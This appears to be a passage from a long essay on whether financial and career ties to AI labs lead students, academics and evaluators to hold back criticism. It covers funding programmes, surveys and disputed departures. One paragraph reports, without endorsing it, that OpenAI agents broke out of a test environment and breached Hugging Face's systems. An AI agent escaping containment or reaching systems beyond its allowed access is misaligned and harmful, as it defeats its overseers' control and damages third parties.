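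An essay from early 2023 describes similar self-censorship, but most of the fears it reports were about annoying an important funder, not about losing a job at a lab. Its author had moved to Berkeley to work among safety researchers and was surprised to keep hearing that people were suppressing criticisms. The author thought that people exaggerated the risk and should speak even if it was real, but admitted to having less to lose than most. An experienced software engineer could go back to an ordinary technology job if everyone in the field took offence, while a student trained only for AI safety has no such career to return to.

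### Keeping quiet to gain influence

Some people who stay silent say they do so to be useful rather than to protect themselves. In a 2025 online debate about whether safety researchers at the labs should publicly support a ban on the most advanced AI, one such researcher declined to do so. The researcher was not worried about being fired, but argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and managers, making it harder to improve safety at the company. The researcher also doubted that a ban was politically feasible and asked readers to consider honest disagreement as an explanation before concluding that the job had corrupted anyone.

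Under the counterfactual test, a researcher who stays quiet because of doubts about a ban is not self-censoring, since those doubts would remain if the researcher left the company. Staying quiet to protect influence does count as self-censorship, as it does when an evaluator stays quiet to protect access.

A student can reason in the same way before being hired. She may think that joining a lab is the best way to make it safer, so it would be irresponsible to spoil her chances by signing an open letter. This argument depends on a stronger assumption than it seems to. Suppose she expects a 20% chance of a lab job if she stays quiet and a 15% chance if she signs. Silence then raises her chance by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if she would do at least 20 times as much good in the job as her signature would do, since 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. She should also count only the good she would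 do in the job beyond what the lab's second choice would have done.

That could still favour silence, because one more signature on a long letter may achieve almost nothing, while a good safety researcher at the right lab might achieve a lot. The argument is more worrying because people can use it at every stage of a career. A new employee can say that influence will come with promotion, and a manager can say that influence depends on the executives' trust. Other participants in the 2025 debate objected that if everyone inside reasons like this, policymakers will see calm experts and conclude there is nothing to worry about.

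Several lab employees said in that debate that they would support a moratorium or a slowdown. One, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, reported regularly saying such things inside the company with few social consequences, but did not expect the same at other labs. A former employee of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, recalled a vague fear of talking publicly, mainly while at OpenAI, and in hindsight could often find nothing specific to be afraid of. The fear persisted even during a period when the person hardly cared about keeping the job.

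That first-hand admission fits Penney's account, in which people conform to a local norm, better than it fits the idea that they weigh pros and cons. But it comes from an employee. Students might be less afraid because they have less to lose today, or more afraid because they know less about what a lab will tolerate.

### When academics take the job

Academics who move to a lab are no longer outside critics. Chandar and Frazier, who chose not to join one, wrote in September 2026 that friends and colleagues had left academic posts, including at their own universities, Stanford and Texas. They call the concentration of expertise inside the companies the "Silicon Tower". As an example of what the companies can offer, they say AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median OpenAI researcher works. They worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI.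 That could happen without any self-censorship if the people who know enough to criticise the labs go to work for them.

Their essay also shows that some people who could work at a lab choose not to and say so publicly. An academic at New York University told Fortune that his university commitments came first despite "many" offers. People who turn labs down are more likely to write about it than people who are still hoping for an offer, so these cases can't show how students in general behave.

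Tiku reports that the economists Alexander Imas, who joined Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, are on leave from their universities. Having a professorship to return to should make it easier to disagree with an employer. It also gives the company some of the authority of an independent expert. All three had published research on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI before they moved, which might reflect a selection effect, although many economists without lab jobs have studied the same subject.

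Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI's impact on workers, expected the new recruits to push their companies to release more data, but said that the public would lose something if they could no longer speak freely. Brad Carson, a former university president, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, so he has no obvious interest in making the industry look bad. But he would not name the companies, so nobody can check his account. It also describes employers blocking papers, not authors censoring themselves. It is indirectly relevant to students, because an applicant who hears such stories may conclude that the companies value discretion.

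Companies say they publish unwelcome findings too. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, said in May 2026 that its research helps produce better data even when the results reflect badly on AI. The information that academics gain by joining a lab may also be less valuable than it seems. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI until May 2026, had pushed the company to share its data on how people use ChatGPT. She ended up telling policymakers that such data could not show whether an AI agent was about to replace a particular worker.

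### Critics whom labs hired or turned away

Clear cases of labs hiring people who had attacked them are hard to find. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes a move by someone who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the field's research, and who believed Anthropic might be the best place to do good. The move suggests that Anthropic is willing to hire people who have publicly worried about AI. But Anthropic also worries about AI publicly, so this is different from hiring someone who had campaigned against the company.

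No one in the discussions above says they lost an offer from a frontier lab because of criticism, either. The nearest case is in the replies to the 2023 essay. One person had thought fears about speaking out were irrational until an organisation rejected their job application because they did not accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They had criticised the view in writing. They thought the decision was perfectly fair and were grateful for the explanation, but concluded that people with such fears were more right than they had supposed. The employer was not an AI lab, and an organisation built on longtermism has a better reason to require agreement with it than a lab has to require silence about its safety record.

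Rejected critics would rarely know whether their criticism was the reason. Suppose a lab hires 2% of ordinary applicants, and having criticised the lab halves an applicant's chances to 1%. The lab would then reject 98% of ordinary applicants and 99% of critics, so hardly any critic could tell that the criticism had mattered. Even a researcher with the lab's hiring records would need about 2,300 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Neither the lack of complaints nor the fear of rejection is therefore evidence of whether criticism hurts an applicant's chances.

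### How common is it?

Judging by the testimony, some aspiring lab employees probably hold back criticism. Several people reported this reluctance independently enough to be credible, and some of them had no wish to exaggerate it. But nearly all of them were describing other people. The first-hand accounts come from people already employed at a lab, concern funders, or describe a change of mind. None comes from a student who says they dropped a criticism because they wanted a job at a lab. The evidence is not enough to determine whether one student in twenty does this or one in two.

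Nobody seems to have surveyed students and researchers on whether they avoid criticising labs they hope to join. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, which would have been a good opportunity to ask, but it covers where alumni work, what funding they received, what they published and how much credit they give the programme. Taking part was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so anyone the labs had shut out would probably be missing. An independent researcher has also invited junior staff at AI safety organisations to fill in a four-minute questionnaire on whether the prestige of senior colleagues keeps them quiet, but the invitation includes no results. Because the questionnaire is about speaking up to one's own bosses, even a large response would not show whether students hold back criticism of prospective employers.

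A useful survey could copy Kempner's and ask fellows directly and anonymously whether they have ever withheld criticism of a lab to protect their job prospects. If all 446 MATS fellows answered and 30% said yes, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But fellows who fear the labs may be afraid to answer, even anonymously.

Social scientists use list experiments for such cases. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share for whom the sensitive statement is true, and almost nobody has to reveal their own answer. This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 446 respondents, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points, so a result of 30% would be compatible with anything from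 10% to 50%. For a more precise estimate, researchers would have to survey students and applicants well beyond MATS.

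## University researchers who take company grants and computing credits

A lab can't dismiss a tenured professor, so tenured professors have less to fear from it than students who want to work there. But research groups need money and computing power every year, and a professor who plans to ask a company for more next year has a reason to be careful about criticizing it now.

### How much control each kind of support gives

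A company that makes an unrestricted gift chooses who gets the money, but the recipient owes it nothing afterward. In 2024, Google told applicants for its Academic Research Awards that such gifts carry no legal requirements once it has selected a project. Google has control when it selects projects, and again if the professor reapplies. It scores proposals partly on how well they fit its own research interests and its AI Principles, the company's published ethical commitments. A study of whether Google breaks those principles could in theory score well, but few professors would want to rely on that.

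A sponsored project is a contract for a particular piece of work. The contract may let the company read a paper before publication, or delay publication while the company applies for a patent. Some of Google's awards are closer to this model because they require researchers to use a particular product or method. Google judges these proposals partly on how well they use that product, and recipients must normally publish the software they develop.

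A company's computing credits pay only for its own services. Recipients have to follow the company's usage rules, and it can suspend their accounts.

A joint appointment gives the company more control, because the professor also becomes its employee. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing about certain topics. Academics who write papers with Google's researchers may face the same review. The paper also describes Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry and whose faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla find the institute largely quiet about ethical problems at its funders, but accept that the funding isn't necessarily the reason.

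Conference sponsorship affects the most people, but probably gives a company the least control over any one of them. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* examined the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2021. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all among the ten companies that sponsored the most conferences. At one 2021 conference, a company that gave $50,000 or more could expect 34 benefits. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that the article offered no evidence that companies control research. He said registration fees covered the core costs of the conferences he had worked on, and sponsors paid for extras, such as student travel, that the organisers could do without.

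Companies may have more influence through the people who organise discussions. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the workshops on ethics or fairness held from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation with a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer now

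The companies have greatly expanded their academic programmes in 2026, mostly to help scientists use AI. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promises free access for 100,000 researchers, as part of more than $250 million it has committed to outside science through 2027. At the launch in July, which Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), successful applicants could use the company's most advanced models and invite four collaborators. By late November, OpenAI was offering new applicants only three subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan, according to its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Researchers with earlier awards keep their original terms.

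Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists and offers larger grants of credits for individual projects. It also has an older programme for safety researchers, which it says does not include access to unreleased models. Google gives money as well as computing. Its academic research awards are worth up to $100,000 this year (Ogar, 2026), and its charitable arm offers much larger grants (UCSC, 2026).

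| Programme | Most that one recipient can get | Eligible research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months | Responsible use, risks and social impact of AI |
| OpenAI ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three Plus subscriptions for up to 12 months | Natural sciences, mathematics, engineering, computer science |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free credits | AI safety and alignment |
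| Anthropic AI for Science | $50,000 in credits per project | Scientific research, after a biosecurity check |
| Anthropic Team plan for scientists | 25 places, free or $15 a month each, for 12 months | Natural sciences, mathematics, engineering, computer science and related fields |
| Google Academic Research Awards, 2026 | $100,000 | Quantum computing |
| Google.org AI for Science, 2026 | $3 million | Uses of AI in science |

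The published terms do not give the companies a right to approve papers. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* says the wider world should be able to evaluate the company's products and welcomes research papers about them. It asks researchers to report security problems immediately, and warns that OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a paper concerns security or misuse, without explaining what those actions might be. The policy is old and mentions GPT-3, but OpenAI still directs applicants for research credits to it.

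The August 2026 rules of Anthropic's AI for Science programme contain nothing about approval of papers either (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic chooses recipients at its sole discretion and may cancel the programme at any time. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and they let the company use their names and photographs in advertising worldwide, forever. Such advertising could embarrass a professor who later criticises Anthropic, but it doesn't prevent the criticism.

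Google also keeps sole discretion over who gets its research awards. It may pay the awards through a donor-advised fund, a charity that passes on money according to the donor's wishes. If a professor's paper thanked only the charity, readers wouldn't know the money came from Google.

Companies therefore have most of their power over a researcher when the researcher applies again. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company judges proposals by how well they fit the programme's research priorities. Anyone who needs more credits must reapply and describe their progress, so OpenAI can learn what they found before it decides. None of the three companies promises in these programme terms that criticism won't count against an applicant. They could easily make such a promise, though outsiders would struggle to check whether they kept it.

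The credit grants are probably too small to silence many professors. If criticising OpenAI carried a 5% chance of losing a $1,000 grant, the expected loss would be $50. At the same odds, the expected loss on a $50,000 grant from Anthropic would be $2,500, which a group with other funding could risk. But many academics have no budget for cloud computing and may be unable to do a project without the credits.

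Company grants and credits seem more likely to influence what academics study than to make them censor themselves. A biologist can get up to $50,000 in credits to use Anthropic's models, while a researcher who wants to study the risks of OpenAI's models can get $1,000. Sociologists, lawyers and philosophers, who might study how ChatGPT affects its users, can apply for the $1,000 but not for OpenAI's free subscriptions. Google funded 56 projects in 2025, when its categories included privacy and safety. In 2026, it asked only for proposals on quantum computing, so a professor with a safety project had nothing to apply for. The companies may not be trying to avoid scrutiny, since faster medical research is a good reason to give scientists AI models. But this funding makes questions about the companies less attractive to study than questions their models can help to answer.

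### How many academics have company ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project* is the best-known attempt to count these ties, although its data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Abdalla and Abdalla listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. "Direct funding" in the table means that a professor had ever won a grant or award from one of these companies. "Any tie" also counts company funding during a doctorate or postdoctoral post, and past work for a company, including internships and consulting. The percentages leave out professors whose ties the researchers couldn't determine.

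| Group | Direct funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| 135 who work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

If none of the professors whose funding is unknown had received direct funding, the share for the whole group would be 77 out of 267, or 29%. If all of them had, it would be 73%. The 52% may well be too high, because a single award listed on a professor's website is enough to show a tie, while ruling one out takes a full CV. Abdalla and Abdalla also warn that these four elite universities don't represent all of academia.

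Abdalla and Abdalla found that professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, though their study is often read as evidence that companies have bought off AI ethics. More importantly, they measured ties to companies but didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors said about those companies, so the study can't show whether funding kept anyone quiet. They also say they can't prove that companies intend to influence academics. They do believe that repeated friendly contact makes researchers more likely to adopt a company's views, but that would be sincere agreement rather than self-censorship.

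Industry money looks less dominant in a count of papers than in a count of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding and 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* counts a professor as funded after one Google award in a 20-year career, but most of that professor's papers would not count as industry-funded in the conference analysis. The 10% is a minimum, since researchers don't acknowledge every source of support.

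Gnewuch and Ruas then compared the papers by funding source. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other more than one would expect, and cited newer work. The citation gap may exist because companies picked better researchers or more fashionable topics. Citation counts also don't measure whether funded researchers criticise companies less, which would be more useful to know here.

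Conflicts of interest are more common in research on how computers process language, the field that produced chatbots. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds them in about a third of peer-reviewed papers, but doesn't treat a conflict as a problem in itself.

Researchers in natural language processing also depend on companies' products. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, took a random sample of 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference and found that 87 used a pre-trained model, nearly always one from industry. They stress that this doesn't prove companies have captured the field. And the developer of an open-weight model has little power over individual critics who use it.

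Kirkham points out that company support can also help a professor win public money. Public funders often prefer applications with an industrial partner, and Microsoft's research division was a partner on grants worth more than £340 million from a British research council. A professor who upset Microsoft might therefore worry about losing public grants too. Universities add to the pressure when they judge staff by the grant money they bring in. Kirkham doesn't identify a computer scientist who lost a grant by upsetting a company.

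### Do funded researchers favour their funders?

The closest evidence for a technology company is *Google Academics Inc*, an old report by a campaign group, the Tech Transparency Project. It identified 330 papers on public policy from 2005 to 2017 whose authors had financial links to Google. It reports that the overwhelming majority supported Google's positions and that 65% didn't disclose the link. The number of papers on competition law rose sharply while American regulators were investigating the company.

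These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The group did not compare the papers with work by unfunded academics, who may also have written more about competition law during a major investigation. For many authors, it searched for everything they had published on the relevant topics after the year of their first Google award, so some papers may have had little to do with the money. Google dismissed the campaign behind the research because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that by making this objection, Google accepted that funding can bias research.

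Medicine has much better evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in the sponsored studies as in the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
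|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product in their conclusions, about 80 of 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The data on harms are too limited to show a difference.

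Cochrane found that the sponsored studies were as well designed as the others by the usual measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from choices that those measures miss, so sound-looking methods are not enough reason to trust a funded AI paper. The mismatch between results and conclusions matters even more for self-censorship, because an AI researcher could likewise report every number honestly and then describe an embarrassing result gently in the conclusion.

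*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media of how much such choices can matter. A study of the 2020 US election, done in collaboration with Meta, found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The result was significant before the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes at once (p = 0.015), but not afterwards (p = 0.076). When Meta studied benefits to users' well-being, its researchers accepted anything below 0.1, a threshold the election result would have met. The problem is the inconsistent threshold, since correcting for many outcomes is good practice.

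The size of the drug-industry effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. A drug trial tests whether the sponsor's product works, so one result is clearly better for the sponsor. Most company-funded AI papers propose a method or use a model as a tool, and don't evaluate the company. Drug companies also ran many of the sponsored trials themselves, while a professor with free credits designs the study and writes the paper without the company.

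In medicine, the degree of company control seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may prefer to pay the full cost of trials they expect to succeed, so the difference doesn't prove that outside money reduces bias. But if control matters similarly in AI, joint appointments and sponsored projects deserve more suspicion than a small grant of computing credits.

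Even a clear funding effect in AI might come entirely from how companies choose whom to fund, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Suppose that 50 of 100 professors think a lab's safety practices are adequate, and the lab funds 20 of those 50. All 20 funded professors will defend the lab, but only 30 of the 80 unfunded ones will. Nobody has changed their mind or kept quiet, yet the funded professors will publish more and may get more influential posts.

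### Two disputed departures

In two well-known cases, researchers lost their positions after criticising a technology company with links to their institution's donors. Both institutions denied that the criticism was the reason.

Barry Lynn led a team that studied corporate monopolies at New America, a think tank in Washington. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. In June 2017, Lynn publicly praised the European Commission for fining Google €2.42 billion. In August, The New York Times reported that Schmidt had expressed displeasure to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who then told Lynn that his team had to leave. Slaughter denied that Google had influenced the decision and said the reason was that Lynn had not worked openly and cooperatively with colleagues.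 Google also denied any part in the decision.

Whichever account of the departure we believe, New America had pressured Lynn, its own employee, over a funder's reaction. In an earlier email, which the newspaper quoted, Slaughter urged him to think about how he was endangering funding for others. Lynn spoke anyway, but a colleague who received such an email might not have.

Joan Donovan's case is harder to assess. She ran a research project on online misinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School and had obtained internal Facebook documents that a former employee leaked. In a complaint that became public in December 2023, she alleged that Harvard had closed her project to protect its relationship with Meta and people connected to the company. She pointed out that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Meta's chief executive and his wife, had pledged Harvard $500 million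 for an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence.

Harvard replied that its rules require a faculty member to lead such a project, that Donovan was not one, and that it had failed to find a professor to take over. It said it had not fired her and had offered her part-time teaching. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it had played no part in her departure. Harvard's rule is a plausible reason to close the project, but a university could also enforce such a rule more strictly against someone who worried its donors. Only a comparison with similar projects whose leaders had not caused such concern could show whether that happened here.

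Both critics spoke out, so neither case is itself self-censorship, but hearing about them could lead other researchers to keep quiet. A professor who thinks Donovan's account is only 30% likely to be true may still decide not to risk criticizing a company, especially at a university that hopes for a similar gift.

### The case for taking the money

Professors who accept company support can point to others who took it and still criticised the company. The Tech Transparency Project, which had good reason to play down such cases, acknowledges that some of the Google-linked papers in its collection criticised Google. A professor with a secure job and an unconditional gift may also gain more from publishing an important critical paper than from receiving another gift.

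Without company support, some critical research would not happen. OpenAI says it especially wants to give credits to researchers with little money, and its suggested topics include bias, misuse and the weaknesses of its own models. A researcher who uses $1,000 of free credits to find a serious flaw has improved scrutiny of OpenAI, even if they describe the flaw more politely than they otherwise would have. Abdalla and Abdalla, who sharply criticize company funding, accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies keep secret.

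Company funding may have wider benefits too. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that academics with industry funding published more than others. Dietterich argues that companies and academics often want the same things from research, such as more reliable models and better privacy, so companies don't need to push anyone towards those subjects. He also suggests that academics may influence companies, because companies have hired so many professors to run their laboratories. But he thinks that in research on who gains and loses power from AI, academics must act as a counterweight to industry and should be ready for company money to disappear.

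This defence is most convincing for technical research that a company would welcome whatever the result. It is less convincing for research on whether a company should be doing what it does, where self-censorship would do the most harm.

### Disclosure, pooled funds and public computing

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It would help readers judge a paper, especially if researchers had to list credits, free subscriptions and second jobs as well as grants. Even direct recipients of Google's money failed to disclose it in 26% of cases, according to the Tech Transparency Project. But a professor who fears losing a grant will be just as afraid after declaring it. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore favour severely reducing financial relationships over disclosing them.

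A pooled fund would stop companies from choosing which researchers get their money. Several companies would pay into it, and independent reviewers would choose the recipients without telling them which company's share they received. Kirkham proposes a similar scheme in which companies fund a field and reviewers with no link to them judge anonymous proposals. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation have run a partial version, a $20 million programme on fairness in AI in which the foundation chose the recipients.

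Suppose five companies each pay $1 million into a fund that gives 50 research groups $100,000 each. If one company withdraws because of a critical paper, each group loses $20,000 on average. The critic has much less to fear than a professor who would lose a whole $100,000 grant from that company. But the other 49 groups would also lose money, and they might pressure the critic, as Slaughter did Lynn. Requiring companies to commit their money for five years at a time would reduce that risk.

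The tobacco industry's experience shows why the companies must not control the fund. American cigarette makers set up a joint research council with distinguished scientists as advisers. By 1986 it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the industry's lawyers often decided what to fund, and refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

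Public computing would give academics an alternative to company credits. The National AI Research Resource, the US government scheme described earlier, is moving from a pilot to a permanent version, but the pilot depended partly on contributions from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. OpenAI's commitment to outside science is about seven times the government's $35 million award for the scheme's operating centre, though the two sums fund different things.

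Public computing would not help a professor examine a closed model. Kirkham suggests giving qualified academics a legal right to study large companies' systems, with an independent body deciding who gets access. That would deal with academics' dependence on companies' permission, which neither public computing nor pooled money can remove, but it would need legislation and a regulator able to enforce it.

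Universities could act sooner. Kirkham recommends that they stop counting industry money in promotion decisions and redirect part of that money to research that companies are unlikely to fund. A professor would then lose less by offending a company, and a colleague with an awkward question about that company might get a grant to study it.

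## Research groups funded by AI investors and employees

Many of the groups that examine frontier labs full-time depend on donations from foundations and wealthy individuals. A lab can't cut off this money the way it can cut off a professor's credits. But some of the donors have invested in labs, so the groups' funding depends indirectly on the success of companies they may examine. Lab employees may soon become large donors too.

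### Where the money comes from

The biggest funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped found it. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, they give through their own foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, so they work closely with Coefficient Giving. Their Facebook fortune supplied most of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, TNW reports in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

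Most of this money therefore didn't come from AI, but the couple also invested in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written reference page, reports that in 2025 they moved a $500 million stake in the company into a non-profit vehicle. Bass (2026) claimed on X that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Bass wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, so the figure needs confirmation from the foundation's accounts. If the shares do belong to a charity, Moskovitz and Tuna no longer get richer when Anthropic's value rises, but the charity has more to give away.

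Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, received $36,566,000 from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. TNW argues that scrutiny of the labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". But the stake that critics attribute to Moskovitz and Tuna is in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so it gives Redwood no obvious reason to go easy on OpenAI and might even give it a reason to be harsh.

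Epoch AI, the research group that tracks the labs' computing power, relies much more heavily on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, about 96% of the donations with a stated amount. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, gave $600,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, gave another $646,000. The list doesn't include Tallinn's current shareholdings. Epoch AI also has contracts with AI companies and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It discloses all this and says it seeks partners who will leave it full editorial control.

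MATS's *Financial Transparency* reports that the fellowship programme received about $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI gave it subscriptions worth about $120,000. A rule against company funding would bar the subscriptions but allow Coefficient Giving's gifts, which were almost 130 times larger.

A lab's share price gives a grantee little reason to keep quiet, even if its funder owns shares in the lab. The grantee has more reason to worry about whether the funder wants to protect the lab. Suppose half of a foundation's assets are shares in one lab, and a harsh report cuts the lab's value by 2%, which would be a very large effect for one report. The foundation loses 1% of its assets. If it cuts every grant in proportion, a group with a $36 million grant loses $360,000. The group's expected loss would be the same if the report created a 1% chance that the foundation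 would be annoyed enough not to renew the grant.

### When lab employees become donors

Anthropic's staff could soon have far more to give than the foundations do. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder owns about 1.8% of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the valuation had reached $965 billion and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public offering. At that valuation and with the same holdings, the pledge would be worth about $97 billion.

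Other employees have money to give too. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. Some have promised to donate at least 10% of their income to charities that effective altruists favour, though the promise isn't legally binding.

Much of the money may go to malaria nets and other causes unrelated to AI. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has written that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for non-profits that might review the company. The policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

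Foundations may pass on much of this wealth. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to become one of two main channels for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropy can pay for safeguards sooner than governments can, and that labs shouldn't regulate themselves.

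TNW argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking the labs would shrink just as the need for checks grew. The need would grow if the shares fell because of a serious accident, but if the models had merely disappointed investors, there might be less to fear from them.

### Bak-Coleman's map

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps how money and staff move between AI companies, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. The forum had published an open letter on how embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access to its internal systems, should operate, and had asked companies in it to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

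One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, and helped found a forecasting institute that effective altruist donors support. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded charities that then set up the companies' inspectors.

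The map can show that a tie exists and where readers might want disclosure. Bak-Coleman says that it is not exhaustive and that AI helped to build it, so it may contain errors. It also can't show whether anyone dropped a criticism, and some ties would appear by chance in a small field. If 10% of the people qualified to evaluate AI models had worked at a lab, an organisation that hired 35 of them at random would have a 97% chance of employing at least one former lab worker. The number of ties is therefore less informative than how much money changed hands or whether the former employee still owns shares.

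Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that the investors have given their stakes to charity and the former employees have sold theirs. He considers this irrelevant because he is asking whether the public could reasonably trust the arrangement. He borrows the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. That is a fair test of credibility, but whether an evaluator has sold their shares does matter for self-censorship, since someone who has sold no longer loses money when the lab does.

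METR had faced similar criticism in September. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to testing models. Both points are reasonable, but investigators in a close-knit field may upset a friend by writing a harsh report.

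### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations has a similar problem with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts whom member states appointed to assess the evidence on the technology. A journalist asked Secretary-General António Guterres how an organisation so short of money would support the panel, and he said he was sure funding could be found, according to a United Nations transcript.

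By July 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not disclosed the amounts, any conditions or its members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed below it that it has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

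In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission that anyone softened a finding.

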